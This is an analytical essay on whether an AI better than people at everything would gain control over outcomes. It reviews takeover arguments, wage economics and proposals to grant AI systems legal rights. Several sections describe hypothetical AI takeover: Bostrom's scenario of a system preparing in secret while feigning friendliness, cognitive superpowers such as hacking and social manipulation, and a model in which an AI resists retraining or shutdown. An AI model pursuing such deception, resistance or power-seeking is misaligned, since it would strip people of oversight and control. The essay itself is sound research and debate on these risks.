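# Would an AI better than people at everything control what happens?

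## The argument and the terms it uses

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think that machines may one day do every kind of mental work better than people, and some of them conclude that people would then lose control of the future. A chess engine can beat a person at chess, but it cannot spend prize money, change the rules of the next tournament or win a seat on the chess federation's board. By their reasoning, a system that beat people at everything could do all of this, and could also out-argue their lawyers, outbid their companies and outplan their generals. People might then lose their say in matters far beyond the first contest they lost.

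Marc Warner, the chief executive of an AI company, gave a version of the argument in The Spectator's *What happens when AI surpasses humans?* (2025). He borrows the term "strict domination" from game theory, where one strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do. He uses it more loosely, to mean that one thing is better than another in every respect. Bronze knives displaced stone ones in this way, and cars displaced horses. He argues that the human brain is also a kind of technology, and that a general intelligence running on silicon could strictly dominate it. People would then turn to the machine for most economically valuable work, and its goals would arguably be the most important variable.

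Warner's examples explain how a worse tool loses its job. They explain less well how anyone loses control, because horses never ran the transport system. Getting from displacement to control takes several more steps:

1. A system is better than people at every capability.
2. Capability decides contests.
3. Contests decide the outcomes that matter.
4. Winnings carry over from one contest to the next.
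5. So the system, or whoever directs it, controls outcomes.

Carry-over here means using the gains from one contest, such as money, position or the authority to make rules, to win later ones. The chess engine has no carry-over. Control over outcomes means being able to decide how important matters turn out, including matters outside the contest just won.

Most disagreement about the conclusion is about one of these steps. Some people strengthen the premise about carry-over. They expect early wins to compound into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination. Others amend the premise that contests decide what matters. They expect control to pass gradually, because people can also give it away through everyday choices to hire, consult and rely on the better performer. A more sceptical group rejects the premise that capability decides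 contests, because resources, legal authority and allies also decide them. The last group accepts the premises but takes the conclusion to mean that power would go to the company, government or faction that directs the system.

### Capability, contests and superintelligence

A capability is something a system can do when it has the chance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a more precise philosophical account, in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The framework also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it, so a system can fail a test and still have the competence. Capability also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the range of tasks it can perform and how competently it can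 perform them.

We use "capability" rather than "intelligence" partly because people can observe and measure capability, whereas intelligence has no agreed definition, as *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) points out. The more important reason is that some definitions of intelligence settle the argument in advance. An undated forum post, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, defines intelligence as whatever allows someone to choose what happens despite active opposition. Under that definition, building something more intelligent than people means giving up control to it, and the post acknowledges that the argument needs no further steps. We would still need to find out whether a machine that excels at science, law and persuasion is "intelligent" in that sense. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, objects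 to this shift in meaning from cognitive abilities to the ability to achieve goals in general.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), one of the most careful statements of the worry about AI and power, uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. It expressly leaves out "achieving objectives". Under this definition, the premise that capability decides contests could turn out to be false, so it is worth examining.

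A contest is any situation in which parties want incompatible results and their efforts help decide who gets them. Lawsuits, takeover bids, elections and wars all qualify. An earthquake does not, because nobody's effort decides it, and neither does an exchange that leaves both sides better off. The principle of comparative advantage implies that even a party worse at everything can gain from such exchanges. Luck plays a part in most contests, so the premise is a claim about odds. The forum post gives an example from a team video game in which every 1,500 rating points triple a side's odds of winning. A player rated 14,000 who joins an otherwise even game at the 2,000 level is eight such steps ahead, so the odds that player's side will win are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561 to 1. A modest advantage at each step can therefore compound into near certainty. However, the game gives both teams equal numbers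 and the same rules, and real contests rarely start that way.

Superintelligence is the usual name for a system that meets something like the first premise. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His later definition, now the common one, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman 2025), an announcement from Microsoft's AI division, describes artificial general intelligence as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. According to Asia Times, leading AI companies say they aim to build systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

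The argument's first premise, universal superiority, differs slightly from all of these because it requires the AI to be better than people at everything, by any margin. A superintelligence could be far ahead in "virtually all" domains and still be mediocre at winning trust, and that one gap might matter a great deal in politics. The premise also covers social skills, which rules out the common objection that a brilliant machine would be politically naive.

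The premise is ambiguous about whether the AI is better only than individual people or also than groups. Bostrom compares his superintelligence with individual brains. He does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). But an AI would face groups like these as opponents. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and corporations, and adds that artificial agents could also form groups and use technology. So being better than the best person at each task does not guarantee that an AI could beat a state, although it may be a large step towards that.

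The premise is also stronger than many worries about AI require. Carlsmith asks only that systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and military, business or political strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and argue that quite limited systems can create serious control problems if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. They also argue that capability is not sufficient, because the danger from an autonomous system also depends on its access to the outside world, its ability to persist and the weakness of the safeguards around it. Universal superiority is best understood as the extreme case, so if it would not be enough on its own to give an AI control, no lesser capability would be either.

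### Power to and power over

"Power", like "intelligence", has more than one meaning. Political philosophers distinguish *power to*, the ability to bring about results, from *power over*, the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise do. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, applies this distinction to a simple argument: AI systems will gain power, and whenever one party gains power another loses it, so people will lose power.

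Bales shows that this argument changes the meaning of "power" halfway through. One side's gain is another's loss when power means domination, his term for illegitimate power over someone, but not when it means power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more as well. The standard reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power to do things, since money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, so they don't directly show who will command whom.

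A system could therefore have great power to do things but little power over people. For example, an AI might design better drugs than any laboratory and run factories better than any manager, while people remained free to refuse its products, overrule its plans and switch it off.

That is only partly reassuring, because Bales identifies two further kinds of disempowerment. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. Neither requires anyone to give orders. For example, a system that acquires most of the available land and energy leaves less for everyone else. Bales also imagines people keeping control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those people might live well and govern themselves, yet they would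 have no say in most of what happened. The system in the five-step argument could therefore come to control outcomes without first subduing anyone.

Bales's analysis implies that an AI far better than people at everything might have less motive to dominate them. A system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both motives apply in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the system is strong enough to overpower people but could still gain from their work or be hindered by their resistance. Far above that zone, it could do all the work itself and ignore the resistance. The danger of incapacitation would remain, since a system with vast and open-ended aims could still take the resources people need. Bales regards the case for radical disempowerment as fairly strong if such aims and capabilities are granted, but considers the evidence for granting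 them speculative.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold power over everybody it affects. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it acts at a speed and scale they cannot manage, then perhaps the system itself exercises power. The argument's conclusion therefore has to include the words "or whoever directs it". Lazar also measures power over people by how strongly it affects someone, how much of their life it reaches, and how many people are subject to it, and a chess engine scores close to nothing on all three, however well it plays.

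People can also lose control without anything else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Disruption alone can destroy that ability. If automated systems made food supplies or public information unreliable, people would have less control over their future even if no machine had more.

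### Whether the system wants control

None of the four premises is about what the system wants. A system could be better than people at everything and only answer the questions people ask it, without competing with anyone. The conclusion follows only if the system competes, for itself or on someone's behalf, or if people hand decisions to it.

To compete with people for power, a system needs more than advanced capability. Carlsmith adds that it must make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, and must understand the world accurately enough to recognise what gaining power over people would achieve. Such a system might seek power with no wish to dominate anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain, which may acquire resources and keep its options open because these are effective ways of doing that job. How far this tendency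 would go is disputed. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and a system with a small, short-term goal would have little reason to take over a civilisation.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* states the other possibility most plainly. It is part of the research group's collection of arguments that AI threatens humanity's future. In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them, and control of the future goes with those decisions. Being faster or cheaper might be enough. The group's main objection is that people already own software far better than they are at many things, and this does not seem to disempower them. That objection is fair for tools that do what their owners want, but less persuasive when the owners can no longer tell whether the tools are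 doing so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines human control by its own actions, and *passive* loss of control, in which people come to over-rely on AI for decisions and other important functions. Speakers in public debates seldom argue from superiority alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, counts four speakers who argue that a gap in intelligence by itself makes AI uncontrollable, and twelve who rely on a fuller version in which the system also has goals that conflict with human welfare.

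### The comparison with other species

Much of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from biology. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends largely on what people decide, apparently because of what human minds can do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy alongside much more intelligent machines. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the reasoning in steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so a new "species" with better abilities would take control from humans, and AI will be that species.

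But intelligence does not generally bring dominance among animals. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He calls the analogy "suggestive, but far from airtight". AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* similarly concludes that the argument is somewhat suggestive but does not appear to be valid as it stands, though a valid version may be possible.

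A defender could reply that dominance appears only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. This may well be right, but then we need to know what changes at the threshold, and one plausible answer is culture. AI Impacts lists the objection that people came to dominate through their ability to communicate and store information, not through individual cleverness. Carlsmith observes that a lone, uneducated human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If so, the human case supports the premise about carry-over more than the premise that capability decides contests, because each generation started from what earlier ones had won. AI systems could accumulate knowledge and technology too, so the objection changes the explanation without removing the worry.

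The main weakness of the species comparison is that it ignores how the more capable party comes to exist. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people, as Carlsmith points out, can influence many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. He leaves open whether that influence will be enough.

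## How losing at everything differs from ordinary competitive loss

People, companies and countries lose contests all the time, and most of them go on running their own affairs. Suppose a bakery loses its customers to a new supermarket. The baker can find other work. The supermarket cannot burn down her shop or break a contract with her, because the police and the courts would step in. She may lose the business and her savings, but bankruptcy law lets her start again, and she keeps her vote.

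Three things therefore limit the damage: the loser can turn to something else, a third party enforces the rules, and the stakes are capped. The same limits apply to countries, but more weakly. A country whose steel industry fails can export other things, and it keeps its territory and its government. But no international court can reliably stop an invasion, so a country can lose far more by losing a war than by losing a market.

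A system that beat people at only some tasks would leave them other work to turn to. The AI company Anthropic models this in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and workers move into other occupations, where pay grows faster than it otherwise would have. A system better than people at everything would remove this option, because it would also be better at whatever work they retrained to do.

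Limits on the stakes and enforcement of the rules do not disappear in the same way, because neither depends on the loser being good at anything. A chess grandmaster, for example, still gets only one move per turn against a beginner. But someone has to enforce the rules, and lawsuits, lobbying and policing are contests that the loser could also lose. Whether the loser keeps a place therefore depends on whether anyone still gains by dealing with them and whether anyone can still enforce the rules.

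### Trading with a party that is better at everything

The case that the loser keeps a place starts from comparative advantage, a principle that economists credit to David Ricardo. What matters for trade is how much of one thing a party gives up to make another. Suppose a system and a person can each produce research or food:

| | Research per hour | Food per hour | Cost of one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
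| System | 100 | 50 | 2 units of research |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ unit of research |

The system is 100 times better at research and 25 times better at growing food, but the person gives up less research for each unit of food she grows. Suppose she trades each unit of food to the system for one unit of research. An hour's work gives her 2 units of food, which she trades for 2 units of research. She could have made only 1 unit of research herself in that hour. The system spends 1.2 minutes producing the 2 units of research, whereas growing the food would have taken it 2.4 minutes. Both sides would gain at any exchange rate between half a unit and 2 units of research per unit of food.

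However, the system will never pay more for the food than it would cost the system to grow it. An hour of the person's work can therefore never be worth more than 2.4 minutes of system time, however she bargains. If an hour of system time costs $1,000, her wage can reach $40 an hour, but if it costs $10, her wage cannot exceed 40 cents, which may not be enough to live on. If she has land, she could ignore the system and eat what she grows, but the system's owners may also want the land and be able to pay more for it.

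The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, adds that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it often makes both goods, and its own costs then set the price. In the example, a very large system would need more food than people could supply, so it would grow food as well, and the price of food would settle at 2 units of research. The person would then earn the full 2.4 minutes, the best deal available to her. But buying food would cost the system exactly as much as growing it, so it would gain nothing from the trade and have no reason to care whether she keeps working.

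### The dispute about wages

Matthew Barnett made the pessimistic case about wages in 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts from a standard equation in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>a</sup> *K*<sup>b</sup>

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is *aA* *L*<sup>a−1</sup> *K*<sup>b</sup>. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows. If AI systems can do any job, running more of them is like adding workers, and companies may be able to do this much faster than anyone can build railways or factories. If *a* is 0.6, for example, a hundredfold increase in labour would cut wages by 84% if nothing else changed.

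Barnett thinks AI systems could keep wages up for many years by helping to build factories and invent technology. He expects this to fail in the long run, because technology has physical limits and investment cannot create more land. In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, workers starved, labour became scarce and wages recovered. Wages would no longer have this floor if employers could replace the missing workers with machines that need less energy than a person. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

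People on this side of the argument most often cite horses as a precedent. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, and concludes that no economic law rules out permanent mass unemployment. Horses presumably had a comparative advantage at something throughout, but that didn't prevent the decline. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise argues that comparative advantage guarantees people neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor pay above any particular level.

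The blogger Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, took the optimistic side, although he opened with Ricardo's own warning that machinery might be "injurious to the labouring class". So many readers asked about horses that he wrote a reply. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people differ from horses:

- Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI systems will be much further ahead at some tasks than at others, which leaves room to specialise.
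- People can use new technology to produce more. A horse cannot drive a tractor.
- People own the AI systems and will spend much of the income on things that other people make.

The system's uneven lead explains why trade continues, but wages can still be low. In the worked example, the system is 100 times as productive as a person in research and 25 times as productive in food, so an hour of the person's work is worth at most 2.4 minutes of the system's. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they produce falls far enough. His point about technology is stronger, since it explains why wages rose through two centuries of automation. But for most of that time, new machines still needed people to run them. A reader commenting on the forum version, *What about the horses*, also objects that a new human worker takes about 20 years and some $300,000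 to produce, while another copy of an AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

Restrepo's analysis falls between these positions. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and finds that a worker then earns the value of the computing power that the work saves. The 2.4-minute ceiling is a simple version of the same result. On average, wages end up higher than they were before AI, because people could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and all the computers in the economy might eventually perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion human brains would then supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total computing power.

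A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and the people in it would have to compete with AI systems for both. Restrepo accepts that his argument about average wages fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to expand the supply. Barnett expects scarcity to outweigh that expansion eventually. Much of their disagreement depends on this question, which no evidence yet settles. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes automation as probably raising wages up to some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. If so, years of rising wages would give little warning of the collapse and would not show that the optimists were right.

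Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, on the website of the automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation would make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have other income, such as from investments. In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett also mentions government welfare and charity, but warns that people could lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

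That warning matters more for control than the wage itself. Workers whom others need can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, which gives them some influence even under a hostile government. People who live on dividends and benefits might be rich, but they would depend almost entirely on others to enforce their property rights and pay their benefits.

### Whether contracts could keep the peace

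In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein try to design rules that a powerful AI would have its own reasons to respect. They consider a system whose goals conflict with human ones. Under current law, the company that built the system owns it. The company will want to switch it off or retrain it, the system has reason to resist, and each side does better by striking first.

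They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than cooperation would. If the two sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein concede that a contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to hear the case. They instead propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. A system could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each side earns 3 points per deal, so after 1,667 deals, trade has earned more than a surprise attack would have. They note that corporations already hold these rights, although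 corporations' goals also differ from those of the people they deal with.

The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals, but this holds only if the impatience is mild. If a side values each deal 0.06% less than the one before, its future deals are never worth more than 5,000 points in total, however long trade goes on. With one deal a day, that amounts to discounting the future by about 20% a year, so a patient party would keep trading. But a 0.06% chance per deal that the other side attacks has much the same effect as impatience. The points are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but peace in this model needs trust as well as profit. Salib and Goldstein accept that, even with contract rights, each side should still attack if it expects the other to.

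Some evidence from human affairs supports the idea that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups had roughly equal abilities, and neither could replace everything the other did.

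Fighting destroys resources, which gives both sides a further reason to settle. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more. This is much less reassuring when one side is far stronger. If a system were 99% likely to win and war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting. People could then avoid war only by settling for about 2%.

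How long trade with people stays worthwhile for an AI depends on which resource it is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarcest, people's food and heating use up energy the AI needs, so it would do best to seize the energy supply and let them starve. The dispute between Barnett and Restrepo similarly depends on whether people and machines need the same scarce resources.

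Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation could last well beyond the point where AI outdoes people at every task. Incentives to cooperate run out only when a system can win a conflict with almost no losses, or has so few constraints that human help saves it nothing. A system that is better at every job might meet neither condition, since it could still have a limited supply of chips. But Restrepo's point about prices weakens this argument. If human work is priced at what the system would spend to do it itself, the system stops gaining from trade long before it becomes all-powerful. Its main reason for peace would then be the losses it would suffer in a war, and military superiority reduces those losses.

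### Who enforces the rules

Contracts, dividends, benefits and votes protect the weaker side only while someone can enforce them. The enforcer does not have to be cleverer than the people it restrains. Judges routinely rule against people with better lawyers and more specialist knowledge, and the losers comply because the police can force them to.

However, a system better than people at everything would also be better at policing, military strategy and persuasion, so it might be able to take over or win over the institutions that enforce contracts. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy those institutions. Capture need not be violent, since a system that wrote better legal briefs, funded better campaigns and gave officials better advice could change the rules legally.

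Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to AI systems' rights. The law could forbid the systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to spend money on weapons and political influence, and require them to disclose what they use their computing power for. Human institutions would still have to detect violations by a system better than people at hiding them. Salib and Goldstein therefore also suggest ways to deter an attack, such as an off switch that works some of the time, or a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. These measures need not work perfectly, because they only have to make fighting less attractive than trade, but people would have to keep them working as the system's abilities grew.

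### How small wins add up

Property rights would also give an AI system a way to turn one win into the next. Salib and Goldstein recognise this risk, and a simple calculation shows how it could work. Suppose two sides compete over and over for resources. One of them holds a share *R* of everything, and each unit it stakes counts *s* times as much as a unit staked by its rival, because it is more skilled. If both sides stake the same proportion of what they have, the skilled side wins this share of the stakes:

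*sR* / (*sR* + 1 − *R*)

Suppose the skilled side starts with 1% of all resources and a skill multiplier *s* of 10. If both sides stake everything, the skilled side holds about 9% after one round and just over 50% after two. If both stake only 5% of their resources each round, the skilled side needs 25 rounds to reach a majority. These numbers illustrate the effect but don't forecast it, because nobody has measured *s* for an AI system, treating it as constant is a guess, and mathematical laws of combat weigh skill against numbers in other ways.

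The illustration helps to distinguish between capping the stakes in each round and keeping some resources out of contests permanently. Smaller stakes slow the skilled side but don't stop it, because it wins more than its share of every round. If both sides staked everything, even a multiplier of 2 would give the skilled side a majority after seven rounds. But if people permanently keep 60% of everything out of contests, the skilled side can never hold more than 40%, however skilled it is. The ban on selling votes works this way, as do rules that keep public land off the market. Most wealth has no such protection, and people who could not live on their wages would be under pressure to sell what they had.

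The calculation also assumes that the winner keeps its winnings. The researcher Katja Grace doubts that AI systems would. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a critique of the argument that AI threatens human existence, she argues that AI systems would probably not earn wages, since they would not need them as motivation, and that people would probably own them. The owners would then receive the proceeds, and winning contests would not by itself make a system richer. Granting AI systems property rights, the reform that Salib and Goldstein hope would make peace profitable, would also make it easier for those systems to keep what they win. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system strong enough to be dangerous would have reason to attack at once if it had no rights. Whether granting rights is worth the risk depends on how close a system already is to being able to win.

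### The comparison with corporations

Grace argues that the case for AI taking control proves too much, because the same reasoning implies that corporations would end up in control of the future. Corporations pursue goals, such as revenue, that differ from what is good for people. They already own property and reinvest their profits, and they are far more capable than any individual. Nobody could design and mass-produce an airliner alone, for example. Corporations do cause serious problems, but most people don't regard them as a threat to human survival, and governments broadly keep them in check.

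Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. This seems right. A company's abilities are mostly those of its staff, who can resign, strike, leak documents or testify in court. It also needs customers who can pay. Its opponents can hire equally talented people, so a regulator or a rival faces a larger organisation but not more capable minds. Corporations therefore outdo individuals without being better than people at everything, and most of the ordinary limits on loss still apply.

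But Grace's objection is still useful. She argues that if dependence on people is what keeps corporations in check, the argument about AI has to mention it. The argument would then need a further premise, that the system can do without human staff, suppliers and customers. Universal superiority makes this more likely, because such a system could in principle do every job. But superiority would not make the system independent straight away, because it would still need chips, electricity and enough robots to maintain its buildings. Until it had them, the people who supplied these things could refuse. Companies that gradually replaced their staff with AI, and outcompeted those that did not, would lose their dependence on people one job at a time.

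## The case that superiority brings decisive advantage

Those who expect superiority to bring a decisive advantage accept that even a very capable system would be vulnerable to people while it needed them to supply its chips and electricity, but they think this period would be short. People get chips, electricity and allies by trading, persuading, inventing and planning. A system that did all of this better than people could get them too, and it could behave well until it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

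### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard version of this view. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages" that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The definition describes an ability, so a system could have the advantage and never use it. A country that could defeat any other single country, but not all of them together, would not meet the definition.

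Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help a system get there. Grace summarised them in *Superintelligence 8*, one of the posts she wrote for a reading group on the book:

| Superpower | Use in gaining control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
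| Hacking | Taking computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

A system would not need all six at the start, because it could use some to gain the others. If it were good at AI research but socially inept, it could build itself better social skills. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 8* added that a very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and that one good at business or hacking could raise the money to hire them.

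Self-improvement is an unusually strong form of carry-over. A rich investor can hire clever people but cannot buy herself a better brain, whereas an AI system could spend its earnings on becoming better at earning. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, asked why anyone should expect a sudden jump from this, given that investors' wealth usually grows at a steady rate. One reader answered that improving one's own mind is a new field of investment, and that modern growth looks steady to us but would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. That is a reason to think the returns could be very high, but it gives no estimate of them.

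Bostrom's example of a takeover has four phases. Researchers first build a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The system then takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow explosively. Next it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly. Finally it acts openly, once nobody can stop it. Bostrom also thinks the AI would need much less ability to use its victory than to win it. With no opponents left, he thinks even human-level intelligence would be enough to take over much of the reachable universe, if the AI were patient and internally coordinated. If he is right, one decisive win could determine what happens for a very long time.

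Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if, as Grace's summary explains, it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Being better than any person at everything is therefore not enough to give an AI a superpower. In hacking, for example, it would have to outdo all the world's hackers and security teams put together, not just the best human hacker. A system that met this standard in strategy, persuasion and weapons research would already be close to world domination. The argument therefore depends mostly on the earlier claim that a system would grow from being better than the best person to being better than everyone combined.

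By one estimate in the discussion under Grace's post, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team would need much less if it chose its targets well, for example by taking over armies, or if it could steal faster than the world economy grew. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized than to steal from others. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast growth in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. If growth were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI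 as exceptional.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) doubts that growth would be so fast, and accuses Bostrom of switching between different meanings of "intelligence". If the word means being able to do nearly everything people can do, a superintelligence would probably have all six superpowers, but it would have many separate skills rather than a single quantity that it could keep increasing. If the word instead means one general quantity, like IQ, runaway growth makes more sense, but a system could score highly and still be useless at designing AI systems. An AI better than people at everything would have every skill from the outset, which answers half of this objection but leaves the doubt about speed. One reader replied that a system could improve several skills at once, which is possible, but each skill might run into its own obstacles.

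### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a starker case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "superintelligence" to mean a system that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task", as quoted by Lawfare. Their chapter on a conflict with such a system is called "We'd Lose". *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to the book, describes trying to counter or contain it as risky. The system would not have to hate people to kill them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

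Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a beginner's chess game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The beginner cannot predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can tell which plan a superintelligence would use, but that humanity would predictably lose. If so, the lack of a convincing step-by-step scenario does not count against their argument.

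This is a fair reply to anyone who demands the exact plan, but people are confident about Stockfish because chess engines have beaten strong players in many games under the same rules. There is no such record of conflicts between people and superintelligences, so the prediction requires another reason to think that greater ability would be as decisive outside chess.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superior AI would have a decisive advantage because people have discovered only a small part of what technology can do. A medieval general could have prepared for every weapon he had heard of and still had no defence against aircraft. Biology is one of their main examples. They describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", which suggests that the laws of physics allow machinery far beyond anything engineers can now build. They think the main obstacle to designing such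 machinery is that people don't understand the language of DNA well enough, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would overcome this in less than a week. Even if these details are wrong, the more technology remains undiscovered, the more an AI that is better at discovering it stands to gain, and the harder it is for people to prepare for what the AI might find.

Malo Bourgon argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a system as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine, and would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor. But the comparison with ants assumes an enormous gap. A system could be only slightly better than people at everything, and people might then be able to understand, copy or defend against its discoveries.

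The journalist Timothy B. Lee, reviewing the book in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), thinks Yudkowsky and Soares undermine their own claim about biology. Elsewhere, they argue that some products of evolution and of AI training are so complex that nobody can predict the details, "no matter how clever you are". Lee thinks this is also true of living organisms, wars and elections, so a system would have to test its ideas in the real world, which is slow and often goes wrong. This is a strong objection to the one-week guess but a weaker one to the general argument, since a system that had to run experiments might still learn more from each one than people would.

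Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection that charm and political cunning matter more than intelligence. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define "intelligence" as whatever separates humans from mice, including the abilities that let an orator move a crowd or a soldier aim a rifle. They note that charisma, too, comes from the brain. This definition is broad, but it covers only what brains do. It leaves out money, legal authority and armies, so the claim that greater intelligence wins is not true by definition.

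### Whether chess is a fair comparison

Lee objects that chess differs from the real world in ways that make it easy for the better player to win. Both players can see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. A rogue AI, by contrast, would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

The complexity of the real world does not clearly help the weaker side. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then even a superintelligence could never beat her. Chess leaves much more room for one player to outplay another, and the real world leaves more still. A skilled party can also look for moves outside the expected game, such as persuading the referee. People can do this too. They write the laws and own the power stations, and they could shut down a system that seemed to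 be winning.

Hidden information and luck are more of a problem for the argument. A poker champion will almost certainly beat a beginner over thousands of hands, but she can easily lose any one of them. A system that could make many small attempts unnoticed would be like the champion playing thousands of hands. If its first failed attempt would alert everyone and lead people to shut it down, it would be staking everything on one hand, and would need either very good odds or a lot of patience.

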